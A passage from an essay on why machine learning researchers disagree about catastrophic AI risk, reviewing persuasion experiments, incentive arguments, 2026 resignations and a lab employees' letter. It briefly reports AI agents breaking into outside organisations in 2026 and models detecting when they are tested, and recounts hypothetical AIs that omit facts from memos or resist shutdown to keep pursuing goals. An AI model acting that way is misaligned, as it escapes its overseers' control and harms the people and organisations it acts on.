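If the outreach explanation is right, hearing the case for catastrophic risk should make some researchers less worried. Psychologists call this a backfire effect. An experiment can test for it by asking people for their views, giving them an argument and asking again.

### Field's reading test

After asking 111 experts what they believed, Field ran a small randomized experiment on them. Once respondents had rated the nine statements, they read a short excerpt and rated them again. The survey software picked one of four excerpts at random:

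- *Myths and Moonshine*, in which Stuart Russell summarizes the fears about alignment
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies
- *Situational Awareness*, a vivid and emotional account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED article about a way to block malicious uses of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or extinction and served as the control

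Afterwards, respondents agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither shift was statistically significant. Respondents reacted in much the same way to Aschenbrenner's account and the WIRED article. Field takes this as a sign that people have settled worldviews and may be defensive about them.

The experiment was also too small to detect much. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per excerpt. If people's first and second ratings correlated at 0.8, which is a reasonable guess, the effects of two excerpts would have to differ by almost half a point on the five-point scale to reach significance. That is more than a quarter of the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics on whether the risks are overstated, and participants read for only five minutes.

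A small average shift towards concern could also hide a backlash. If nine readers in ten moved 0.3 points towards concern and the tenth, irritated, moved two points the other way, the average would still move 0.07 points towards concern, although the split would have widened. Detecting this would require data on each person's change. Also, 24 of the 111 respondents never reached the last part of the survey. Some may have been bored or busy, but anyone who quit because the excerpt annoyed them would be in this group.

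Field also asked what readers found most implausible or problematic. One wrote that the excerpt extrapolated naively from a graph, and that the same logic applied to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would eventually give transistors smaller than physics allows. Another compared the excerpt's forecasts to the books of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, which the reader remembered as inferring human-level intelligence from transistor counts. Both objections address the argument itself, and both were probably aimed at Aschenbrenner, who extrapolates trends in computing power. A third reader objected to policy, angry that the US was restricting AI while "enemy nations" overtook it.

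The objection closest to the outreach explanation came from a reader who said the excerpt had no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". The word "usual" suggests that this reader was tired of seeing such writing. But the reader also wanted evidence, and might have rejected a calmer text that had none.

### The Harvard event

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

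Kestin and Soares used the Expert Survey's general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". People chose one of seven ranges. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoints of those ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 did not change.

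The starting mean was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Part of the difference may come from the added assumption, but much of it must come from who chose to attend. People who found the book's title offensive or silly had little reason to come. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates.

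The effect of the event depended on how much people already knew about the arguments:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

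(One more person had heard nothing about the subject.)

The last row describes only two people out of ten, which could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that experts react against a campaigner. Respondents chose "expert level" to describe how much they had heard or read about AI risk, not their skill in machine learning, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. The two who moved down may have found Kestin's counterarguments convincing. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, a point that Kestin and Soares suggest would mean more to people who know the subject well.

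The increases may also overstate how much the talk persuaded people. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. Another 40 people answered only the first poll, and they would include anyone who left because they disliked the talk.

### Gates's interviews with 97 researchers

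In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers one to one. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended experts.

Gates put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited. To illustrate the second, Gates described an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans and learns to get it by leaving awkward facts out of its memos.

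Shermohammed and Gates (2023) report in *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* that the interviewees were fairly evenly split on whether each argument was valid. People who rejected the first argument often said that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch them. Others pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. People who rejected the second argument usually said that nobody would design a system with such incentives, or that humans or other AIs would be watching. The merits explanation predicts reasons like these, though a researcher who resented the question could give them too.

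Gates asked 58 interviewees whether they had changed their mind about anything during the conversation, and 24 (41%) said yes. Gates usually left the question out with interviewees who looked unpersuaded, especially the frustrated ones, who matter most to the outreach explanation. If all 39 people who didn't answer the question would have said no, the share would be 25%.

Of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also estimated when it might. Shermohammed and Gates checked four of these nine and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, so some people may also have changed their minds about timelines after an hour or less of discussion.

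About five months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Gates did not ask how their beliefs had changed, so the 51% may include researchers who became more skeptical. Researchers who had not accepted the first argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had. Shermohammed and Gates think this means that even unconvinced people found the discussion interesting, which is plausible but untested.

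The 95% reply rate is the best evidence here that patient, private conversations don't annoy researchers who have agreed to them, because people who feel harassed don't usually answer the next email. But there was no comparison group, and researchers could have changed their minds for other reasons over the five months.

### Which writing researchers preferred

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 randomly selected conference authors to rate introductions to AI safety on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they were (*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*). A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, received the highest ratings. Essays by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which argue at length that advanced AI could be catastrophic, received the lowest,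 although people in effective altruism tend to admire them.

The researchers consistently wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. This supports the training explanation, since Jordan also complains that people worried about AI risk reason like philosophers. It may also support the outreach explanation, because a text written for one community seems to have put off another.

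However, readers commenting on the study pointed out that the texts differed in content as well as style. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have preferred them because there was less to disagree with. Gates and Burns also didn't ask how much each text had changed anyone's mind, which may not match how much researchers liked it.

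One commenter proposed a cleaner test, in which the researchers would read the same texts with the authors' names swapped. If Cotra's essay became more convincing under the name of a respected machine learning researcher, that would show that the author's identity matters independently of the argument. Gates replied that they probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers to run this test, but thought it was already fairly safe to assume that status matters.

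Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, came to similar conclusions from experience. As a doctoral student in Tübingen, he talked about AI safety with 100 to 200 academics, most of them PhD students. They took him less seriously when he began with extinction and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing what happens inside a neural network. He noticed that professors and postdocs were the quickest to dismiss the problem, though he spoke to only a handful. These are one advocate's impressions of his own conversations, and his pitch improved over time. His listeners may also have taken him less seriously without becoming less worried than before.

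### Randomized tests of tone and messenger

Newer and larger experiments have used members of the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 815 American adults each read one of five randomly assigned packets of articles. Four packets described language models or recommendation systems, either in terms that suggest a mind ("how they think") or in more mechanical ones. The wording made little or no difference to readers' views on questions such as whether humans could lose control of AI. The fifth packet, called "Doomsday", warned of catastrophe and compared AI to nuclear weapons, and it changed readers' views substantially.

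The result suggests that a text's claims matter more than whether it describes a chatbot as if it had a mind. It is weaker evidence about the tone LeCun complains of, since such descriptions are neither hostile nor preachy. The Doomsday packet was alarming, but it also differed from the others in content, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

A smaller, more casual set of polls did find many people lowering their estimates of the risk. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), AI Impacts showed about 570 Americans one argument each and asked them to estimate the chance of extinction or disempowerment before and after. When counterarguments appeared below the argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and seven raised them. In the main poll, which had no counterarguments, 15% lowered their estimates and 20% raised them.

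The first result could mean that the counterarguments persuaded people, and some of the movement in the second was probably noise, so neither is clearly a backlash. One participant in the second rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and people found it about as compelling as the real ones.

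The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, but this doesn't necessarily mean that participants distrusted experts. A commenter noticed that participants were told experts put the risk at around 5%, while the participants' own average was 24%, so someone who trusted the experts completely would have lowered their estimate. The same commenter suggested testing the opinions of named people instead, such as Hinton and Bengio, with LeCun for comparison.

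Other tests aimed to find messages that work. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the US, UK and Australia, in which every story about AI risk increased readers' concern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that talk of extinction moves the public less than talk of jobs, relationships and mental health. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that rated messages. The consultancy recommends starting with present harms, then describing the Hugging Face break-in, and leaving catastrophe until last. This is similar to Hobbhahn's advice about academics, though focus groups are not a randomized test.

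Nobody appears to have run a randomized test of whether the tone or messenger of a risk argument changes how machine learning researchers respond to it. Experiments on the public are a poor substitute, because the same message means something different to each group. A shop assistant reads the claim that AI companies are endangering everyone as a claim about other people, while a researcher at one of those companies reads it as an accusation.

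### What happens outside a single sitting

None of the studies tested an accusing or moralizing message on researchers. Field's excerpts were published essays, Soares was answering polite questions, and Gates took care not to frustrate anyone. Academics who complain about AI safety outreach, though, tend to complain more about their relationship with the people doing it than about the arguments. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compares their suspicion to what people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Hobbhahn, who was on the other side of these conversations, similarly wrote that being persuaded can feel like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses, and he stopped trying to convince people and tried only to explain.

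Suspicion of that kind probably builds up over years. Hobbhahn thought that an academic who took him seriously would be less likely to find the field crazy at the next encounter. If so, a bad first encounter would make the academic more likely to find it crazy, but the effect would appear only at the next one. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could have effects that a single session would not show. A test like Field's mixes people at different stages of this process, because some readers have seen a dozen such essays and others none.

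The experiments also asked for views in private. Ng and LeCun have called the warnings science fiction or worse in front of large audiences, and it would be embarrassing for either to now estimate a 10% chance of catastrophe. A researcher who has argued with campaigners on social media for years would face a similar but smaller embarrassment. An anonymous questionnaire avoids this, which makes its answers more honest but also removes one way outreach could harden people's positions.

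Finally, like the Expert Survey, these experiments miss people who refuse to take part. Suppose one researcher in 20 would respond to a risk argument by becoming less worried, and these researchers are half as likely as others to answer a survey about AI. They would make up about one in 40 respondents. Each of Field's groups had 22 readers, and a group of that size would have a 57% chance of including none of these researchers.

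## Employers, money and changes of job

If pay shapes machine learning researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk, those estimates should change when the researchers change jobs. Nobody can assign researchers to employers at random, but the best-known researchers have talked publicly about the dangers of AI for years, so their statements before and after a job change can be compared.

### Two opposite versions

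The incentive explanation has two versions. In one, companies play the risk down because frightened governments are more likely to regulate them. In the other, companies play it up because danger makes a product sound powerful, because some recruits want to work on the danger, and because large companies can afford to comply with safety rules that would ruin smaller rivals.

Ng is the best-known proponent of the second version. In 2023 he told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and he called that fear a weapon for lobbyists, according to Business Insider. Elon Musk answered that the danger came from computer clusters costing billions and not from "some startup in a garage", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Rules that apply only to the most expensive training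 runs would burden the companies Ng accuses and exempt start-ups, so whether regulation protects large companies from competition depends on where lawmakers set the threshold.

Hinton also replied, calling Ng's idea a conspiracy theory and offering "a data point that does not fit": he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. His departure is a good answer to the claim that scientists who warn about AI do it for their employers, but a weaker answer to Ng's claim about lobbyists, who can use a scientist's warning just as easily whether or not it is sincere.

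Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, thinks the extinction scenarios are science fiction and that they tempt the labs because they help to "recruit certain types of folks", according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end*. Coxon's career partly supports this. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Anthropic's reputation for safety was one of the reasons he moved there from OpenAI. If the labs do recruit this way, they will attract people who already sincerely expect a catastrophe, and their staff will look alarmed without anyone having changed their mind or lied.

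LeCun thinks the warnings are wrong, but he rejects the claim that they are advertising. He told Forlini that when Amodei and Altman say AI could kill everyone, it is "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He also called Amodei "completely deluded" (Constantin 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*), which implies that Amodei believes what he says. Ng accuses the companies of cynicism, so two of the most prominent skeptics disagree about whether the labs believe their own warnings.

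Fewer people argue that self-interest leads some to play down the risk, and they mostly point to particular people, as Hinton did with Huang. An opinion piece in the Financial Express suggests that Nvidia's sales of computing equipment influence Huang, and that Meta's support for open models may influence Zuckerberg. It also mentions venture capitalists who think market leaders want a slowdown to preserve their lead.

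A critic can find a financial motive for either worrying about AI risk or dismissing it, which makes the explanation very hard to refute. It can be tested only if someone says in advance which view a particular job rewards.

### Hinton, LeCun and Bengio

When people used to ask Hinton how he could work on a potentially dangerous technology, he would quote Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American project to build the atomic bomb: "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it." AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that his stance changed after generative AI arrived. Lazarus (2023) interviewed him for *The godfather of AI* minutes after news broke that he was leaving Google. By then Hinton believed that AI could wipe out humanity, and he said he had been unable to sleep for months, presumably because of that belief.

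Hinton's belief seems to have changed before he left Google, since his months of lost sleep came while the company was still paying him. Judged only by his public statements, he would seem to fit the playing-down version, because he said little about extinction as an employee and a great deal as soon as he left. His job affected what he said. He wrote on 1 May 2023 that he had left in order to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company had acted very responsibly, as Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reported. If the most famous researcher at Google felt he had to weigh his words, the silence of less famous employees is weak evidence of what they think.

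Hinton was 75 when he left Google, so he had less to lose than a mid-career researcher. His case can't show how strongly pay would influence someone with a mortgage and twenty years of work ahead.

LeCun joined Facebook in 2013 to start its AI research laboratory and later became Meta's chief AI scientist. By late October 2023 he and Ng were publicly arguing against Hinton and Bengio, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*. He left Meta in late 2025, after the company shifted its priorities towards catching up with competitors. In October 2026, when Meta no longer paid him, he said extinction did not worry him at all.

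LeCun's view did not change when he left Meta, which counts a little against the idea that Meta's interests produced it. But this is a weak test, because his new job also gives him a reason to hold that view. His company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative to large language models and has raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He therefore has a stake in persuading people that today's leading systems are a slow route to advanced AI.

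LeCun's fundraising is harder to reconcile with the claim that people play up the risk to advertise ambitious AI products. He tells audiences that AMI's approach might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", yet he dismissed fears of catastrophe while raising a seed round that was a record for a European company.

Bengio's view may have changed during 2023, while he remained at the University of Montreal. In May AI Business reported that neither he nor LeCun quite agreed with Hinton, and by the end of October VentureBeat placed him firmly on Hinton's side. But the phrase "do not quite agree" is vague, and the disagreement in May may have been about details. At the start of 2023 Hinton and LeCun both worked for large technology companies and Bengio did not, yet LeCun ended up disagreeing with the other two.

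### The resignations of 2026

Coxon's resignation has the clearest financial side. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety left after years of work, and presumably after their stock had vested. Coxon's shares could have been worth a lot, since Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

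Giving up money is good evidence that Coxon is sincere, though it has no bearing on whether he is right. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing the company of gambling with people's lives seems unlikely to make them more valuable, unless Ng is correct that fear sells.

His opinion changed while he was an employee. When he started, the work felt like any other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the philosophical questions to others. Before he quit, he was looking at what the next models were expected to be able to do and found that they frightened him, according to *顶尖AI研究员纷纷离职* (经叔, 2026), a Chinese article based on interviews in *New York* magazine. The version of the explanation in which employees play down the risk predicts the opposite, since he was earning a salary and approaching a large grant of stock.

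Josh Engels, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, announced in September that he was leaving for the testing nonprofit METR, having turned down jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI. 刘晓洁 (2026) reported in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that he had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20% and that the summer's events had made him more worried. He evidently held that estimate while Google was paying him. Joe Benton, who used to lead Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, joined METR at almost the same time, saying that the companies were racing to build machines smarter than any human and that "we" might not survive it.

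David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the weeks after that. His criticism is about carelessness. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and he thinks labs should be run more like nuclear power plants, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Someone could agree with all of this and still put the chance of extinction at 1%. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* reports two more departures from Google DeepMind, by Robert O'Callahan and Bilal Chughtai.

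*New York* magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had left in different years. Some feared losing control of the technology, others objected to military contracts, and some thought they could study unemployment better from outside. According to 经叔, they had known about the risks before they joined, and some had joined because of them. They had since lost trust in the companies and their leaders.

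The resignations are therefore a poor test of whether pay shapes estimates of risk. Most of these people already believed in the danger when they took the job, so they had little reason to raise their estimates when they left. Their experience is better evidence that opinions about risk determine which jobs people take and leave.

Former employees also remain under financial pressure. 经叔 reports that a company may make departing staff sign an agreement not to disparage it if they want to keep shares that have already vested. Some will sign and stay quiet, so the public hears disproportionately from people who refused or had no shares to lose.

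A larger selection effect comes from who resigns and speaks publicly. Suppose that in one year, at a lab of 1,000 researchers, 50 become much more worried about AI and 50 become much less worried. Ten of the first group resign and explain why in public. The second group stay, since the job suits them better than before, and say nothing publicly. Outsiders would count ten changes of mind in one direction and none in the other, although the average opinion in the lab had not moved. The known leavers of 2026 are few, and journalists noticed them because they were alarmed.

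### The July letter

Researchers who stay can also act in ways that seem to hurt their employers. In July 2026, employees of frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about the automation of AI research. They warned that AI could improve so quickly that people would no longer be able to understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace development deliberately.

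One version of the web page lists 1,171 signatories, and by September Nolan put the number above 1,300. The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic cofounders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the idea. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic was glad to see "broad agreement", according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

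The letter looks like strong evidence against the playing-down version, because companies trying to avoid regulation don't normally ask for more of it. It also shows that frontier lab staff can express alarm, at least in this form, without losing their jobs. But there are three reasons to be careful about treating the letter as a sacrifice.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A company gives up very little by preparing a way to slow down, and it might never have to use it. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training while they investigated their models' break-ins, but Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

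A slowdown that binds everyone might also be good for business, because a lab that is ahead would stay ahead and every lab could spend less on the race. Consumers who filed a lawsuit in California on 18 September take this view, according to the Financial Express. They argue that the leading AI companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, because subscribers would get less for their money.

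Signing the letter required no particular view of catastrophic risk. Zvi, who admires the letter, points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that its drafters left out the full scope of the existential threat so that people could sign without endorsing one view of it. He nevertheless concludes that many lab employees "are terrified of what might happen next". The signatories' comments are more mixed. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race towards an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. It is unclear what share of the eligible staff signed, and so how typical these views are.

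### Zuckerberg, Huang and the people who work for them

The most prominent executives on the other side are Huang and Zuckerberg. Huang called predictions of an AI apocalypse "complete nonsense". Zuckerberg argued in a long manifesto in August that concerns about AI are overstated and that the greater danger is one company or government controlling it. Nvidia makes its money from the AI race and Meta has released open models, so both men's views match their companies' business interests.

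That fits the playing-down version, but the views of Meta's other leaders don't. Zhao signed the July letter and commented that society might not be ready for the rate of progress. Later that autumn Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that humanity could lose control of a self-improving AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He said the industry would probably have to leave its "default path" to avoid this. Zuckerberg, Wang and Zhao all presumably gain when Meta does well, so an interest in Meta's success cannot explain why they disagree. Zuckerberg might differ because, as chief executive, he answers to investors and regulators, but Amodei does too and is one of the most alarmed.

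Incentives may also affect what employees believe about competitors. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers think their technology could cause human extinction but keep building it because of commercial pressure and a fear of "less responsible" competitors. An employee who accepts a 10% chance of extinction can still feel comfortable at work if she believes a rival would make it 20%. Her salary gives her a reason to believe the 20% figure, whether or not it affects her 10% estimate. Coxon told Mills that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps to justify pushing ahead.

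If money has its effect here, surveys that collect only probabilities of catastrophe would miss it. It would be better to ask respondents how much more dangerous the world would be if their own employer stopped working on AI.

### Pay and access

People who work at a frontier lab have a financial stake in the company and see systems that the public has not seen. If a researcher's risk estimate shifts after a change of job, either could be the reason. Hinton lost his Google salary and his inside view in 2023. Coxon still had a financial stake and inside access when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but lost them in September, apart from his OpenAI shares.

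Insiders often cite what they have seen firsthand. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, wrote in his comment on the July letter that the recent pace had been "a shock". Coxon said that a model detecting when someone is testing it was once science fiction and is now "just a daily fact" of the work.

Comparing four groups would help to separate pay from access:

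| | Financial stake in a frontier lab | No financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Sees unreleased systems | Current research staff | Outside evaluators, such as METR's |
| Does not see them | Former staff who kept shares, outside investors | Most academics |

Estimates should differ between the two columns if pay drives opinion, and between the two rows if access to the newest models does. Comparing only lab staff (top left) with academics (bottom right) mixes the two effects, which may cancel out. Suppose a financial stake lowers estimates by five points and seeing the newest models raises them by five. Staff and academics would then give the same answer, and a survey would wrongly suggest that neither pay nor access matters. The Expert Survey's equal medians for industry and academia are consistent with such cancellation, although many of its industry respondents probably don't work at frontier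 labs.

Marks's claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" has the same problem. Senior staff probably see more of what is coming. They also tend to own more shares, so the claim is hard to reconcile with the idea that financial interest leads people to play down the risk. But many of them joined early, when few people other than believers wanted such jobs. Marks was also giving an impression rather than a measurement.

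Access cannot be the whole explanation, because Bengio and Hinton have been among the most worried researchers for three years without working at a lab. Access also does not reliably produce worry. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and left no more worried than before, though Meta was then behind its competitors and its models may have been less alarming.

The group in the top right of the table would be the most informative, because METR tests the labs' strongest internal models. 刘晓洁 reports that METR's staff can also read the models' full chains of thought, the written reasoning that models produce before they answer. But METR's staff depend on AI risk for their work, so they have incentives too, and they chose to work there. Engels had already formed an estimate above 20% at Google, but a survey of METR's staff would make it look like a result of his new job.

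## What researchers said in public before and after 2023 and 2026

Prominent researchers have discussed AI risk in interviews and essays since at least 2015, so we can compare what the same person said before and after an event. In the spring of 2023, campaigners published a series of warnings. In the summer of 2026, frontier labs disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations. If the campaigners' outreach causes the disagreement, skeptics should have grown more skeptical after 2023 than after 2026. If researchers respond mainly to evidence, more of them should have changed their views in 2026 than in 2023.

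Neither period is a clean test, because messages and evidence arrived close together in both.

| Date | Event | Message or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Evidence |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Evidence |
| 22 March 2023 | Open letter asks for a six-month pause | Message |
| 29 March 2023 | Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME* | Message |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's extinction statement | Message |
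| July to September 2026 | Four companies disclose break-ins by their models | Evidence |
| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a warning | Message |
| 28 September 2026 | 22 researchers publish a paper on an "intelligence explosion" | Both |

A researcher who became more worried in April 2023 could have been responding to GPT-4 or to the letter that followed it eight days later. It is also hard to tell what skeptics were responding to in 2026. Andrew Ng told Bloomberg TV that September that he was "quite dismayed over the past two weeks", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. He was referring to the new warnings, not to the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier.

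### Who was skeptical before 2023

In January 2015 Eric Horvitz, a research chief at Microsoft, told the BBC that he did not think people would lose control of AI. Two months later Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison is mostly about time, since Mars could become crowded one day but nobody has landed there yet.

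In a November 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom, Geoffrey Hinton said he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorize people. He already doubted that things would go well, and by 2023 he had mainly changed his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive.

In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the field's main learned society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom had defined it. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that for 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. *MIT Technology Review* published his article under the headline *No,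 the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine six weeks later with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether it would be dangerous. Someone can expect it in 40 years and still think the world should start preparing. Hinton, whom Etzioni named among the respondents, is a good example, since an answer matching the views he had given the *New Yorker* would have counted towards the 92.5%.

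The poll is strong evidence of what researchers thought about timelines in 2016, but very weak evidence of their views on risk. It suggests that many senior researchers who seemed relaxed had only put off the question of risk, so they should become more worried when their timelines shorten.

Yann LeCun was skeptical for a different reason. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution and isn't necessarily connected to intelligence, so an AI would lack it unless someone built it in. Russell and Yoshua Bengio then argued with LeCun on Facebook. Russell gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop people switching it off because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun replied that the robot's designers could simply add safeguards to its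 objective, and that they would have to be very stupid not to.

LeCun said something similar in 2026, when he blamed the break-ins on badly designed sandboxes. Both times he attributed the danger to careless engineering that competent people can fix. He held that view four years before the 2023 campaigns, and Ng held his eight years before them.

Ng and LeCun were skeptics before 2023, so that year's campaigns can't have made them skeptics. Earlier outreach may still have played a part, since Bostrom's book was already out and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had issued well-publicized warnings in late 2014. Ng's remark about Mars answered worries of this sort. But LeCun's 2019 essay is hard to read as a backlash, because it consists of an argument about evolution and motives.

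### The campaigns of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, organised the pause letter, which asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed it. When someone claimed that LeCun had signed too, he denied it and wrote that he disagreed with the letter's premise. On 7 April he and Ng held a livestream to explain why they thought a pause was a bad idea.

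Yudkowsky thought the letter's proposal was far too weak. In *TIME* he wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and governments willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Of that spring's outreach, his article is the most plausible cause of a backlash, because he was arguing that states should use force to prevent work much like that of machine learning researchers.

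The Center for AI Safety's statement, by contrast, was a single sentence that did not ask anyone to stop anything, and the organisers checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* says they wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously.

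Even this statement drew suspicion at once. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether it was a marketing ploy, and described the experts as having come together "again", two months after the pause letter. The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted at the time that neither LeCun nor anyone representing Meta had signed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, did not sign either, although he had signed the pause letter. He evidently wanted to slow the companies down without ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war.

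Horvitz did sign, and he seems to have moved furthest of the well-known skeptics of 2015. In 2026 he coauthored the paper on an intelligence explosion. But a signature is weak evidence of a person's estimate of the risk, and Horvitz may have changed his a great deal or only from "this won't happen" to "we should make sure it doesn't".

Not everyone who signed the statement believed AI could cause human extinction. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed it, was surprised by the headlines about extinction, and wrote on his blog within days that he didn't think AI posed that risk at all. He had meant that the risk was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, which he regards as serious but survivable.

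### Did the campaigns change anyone's mind?

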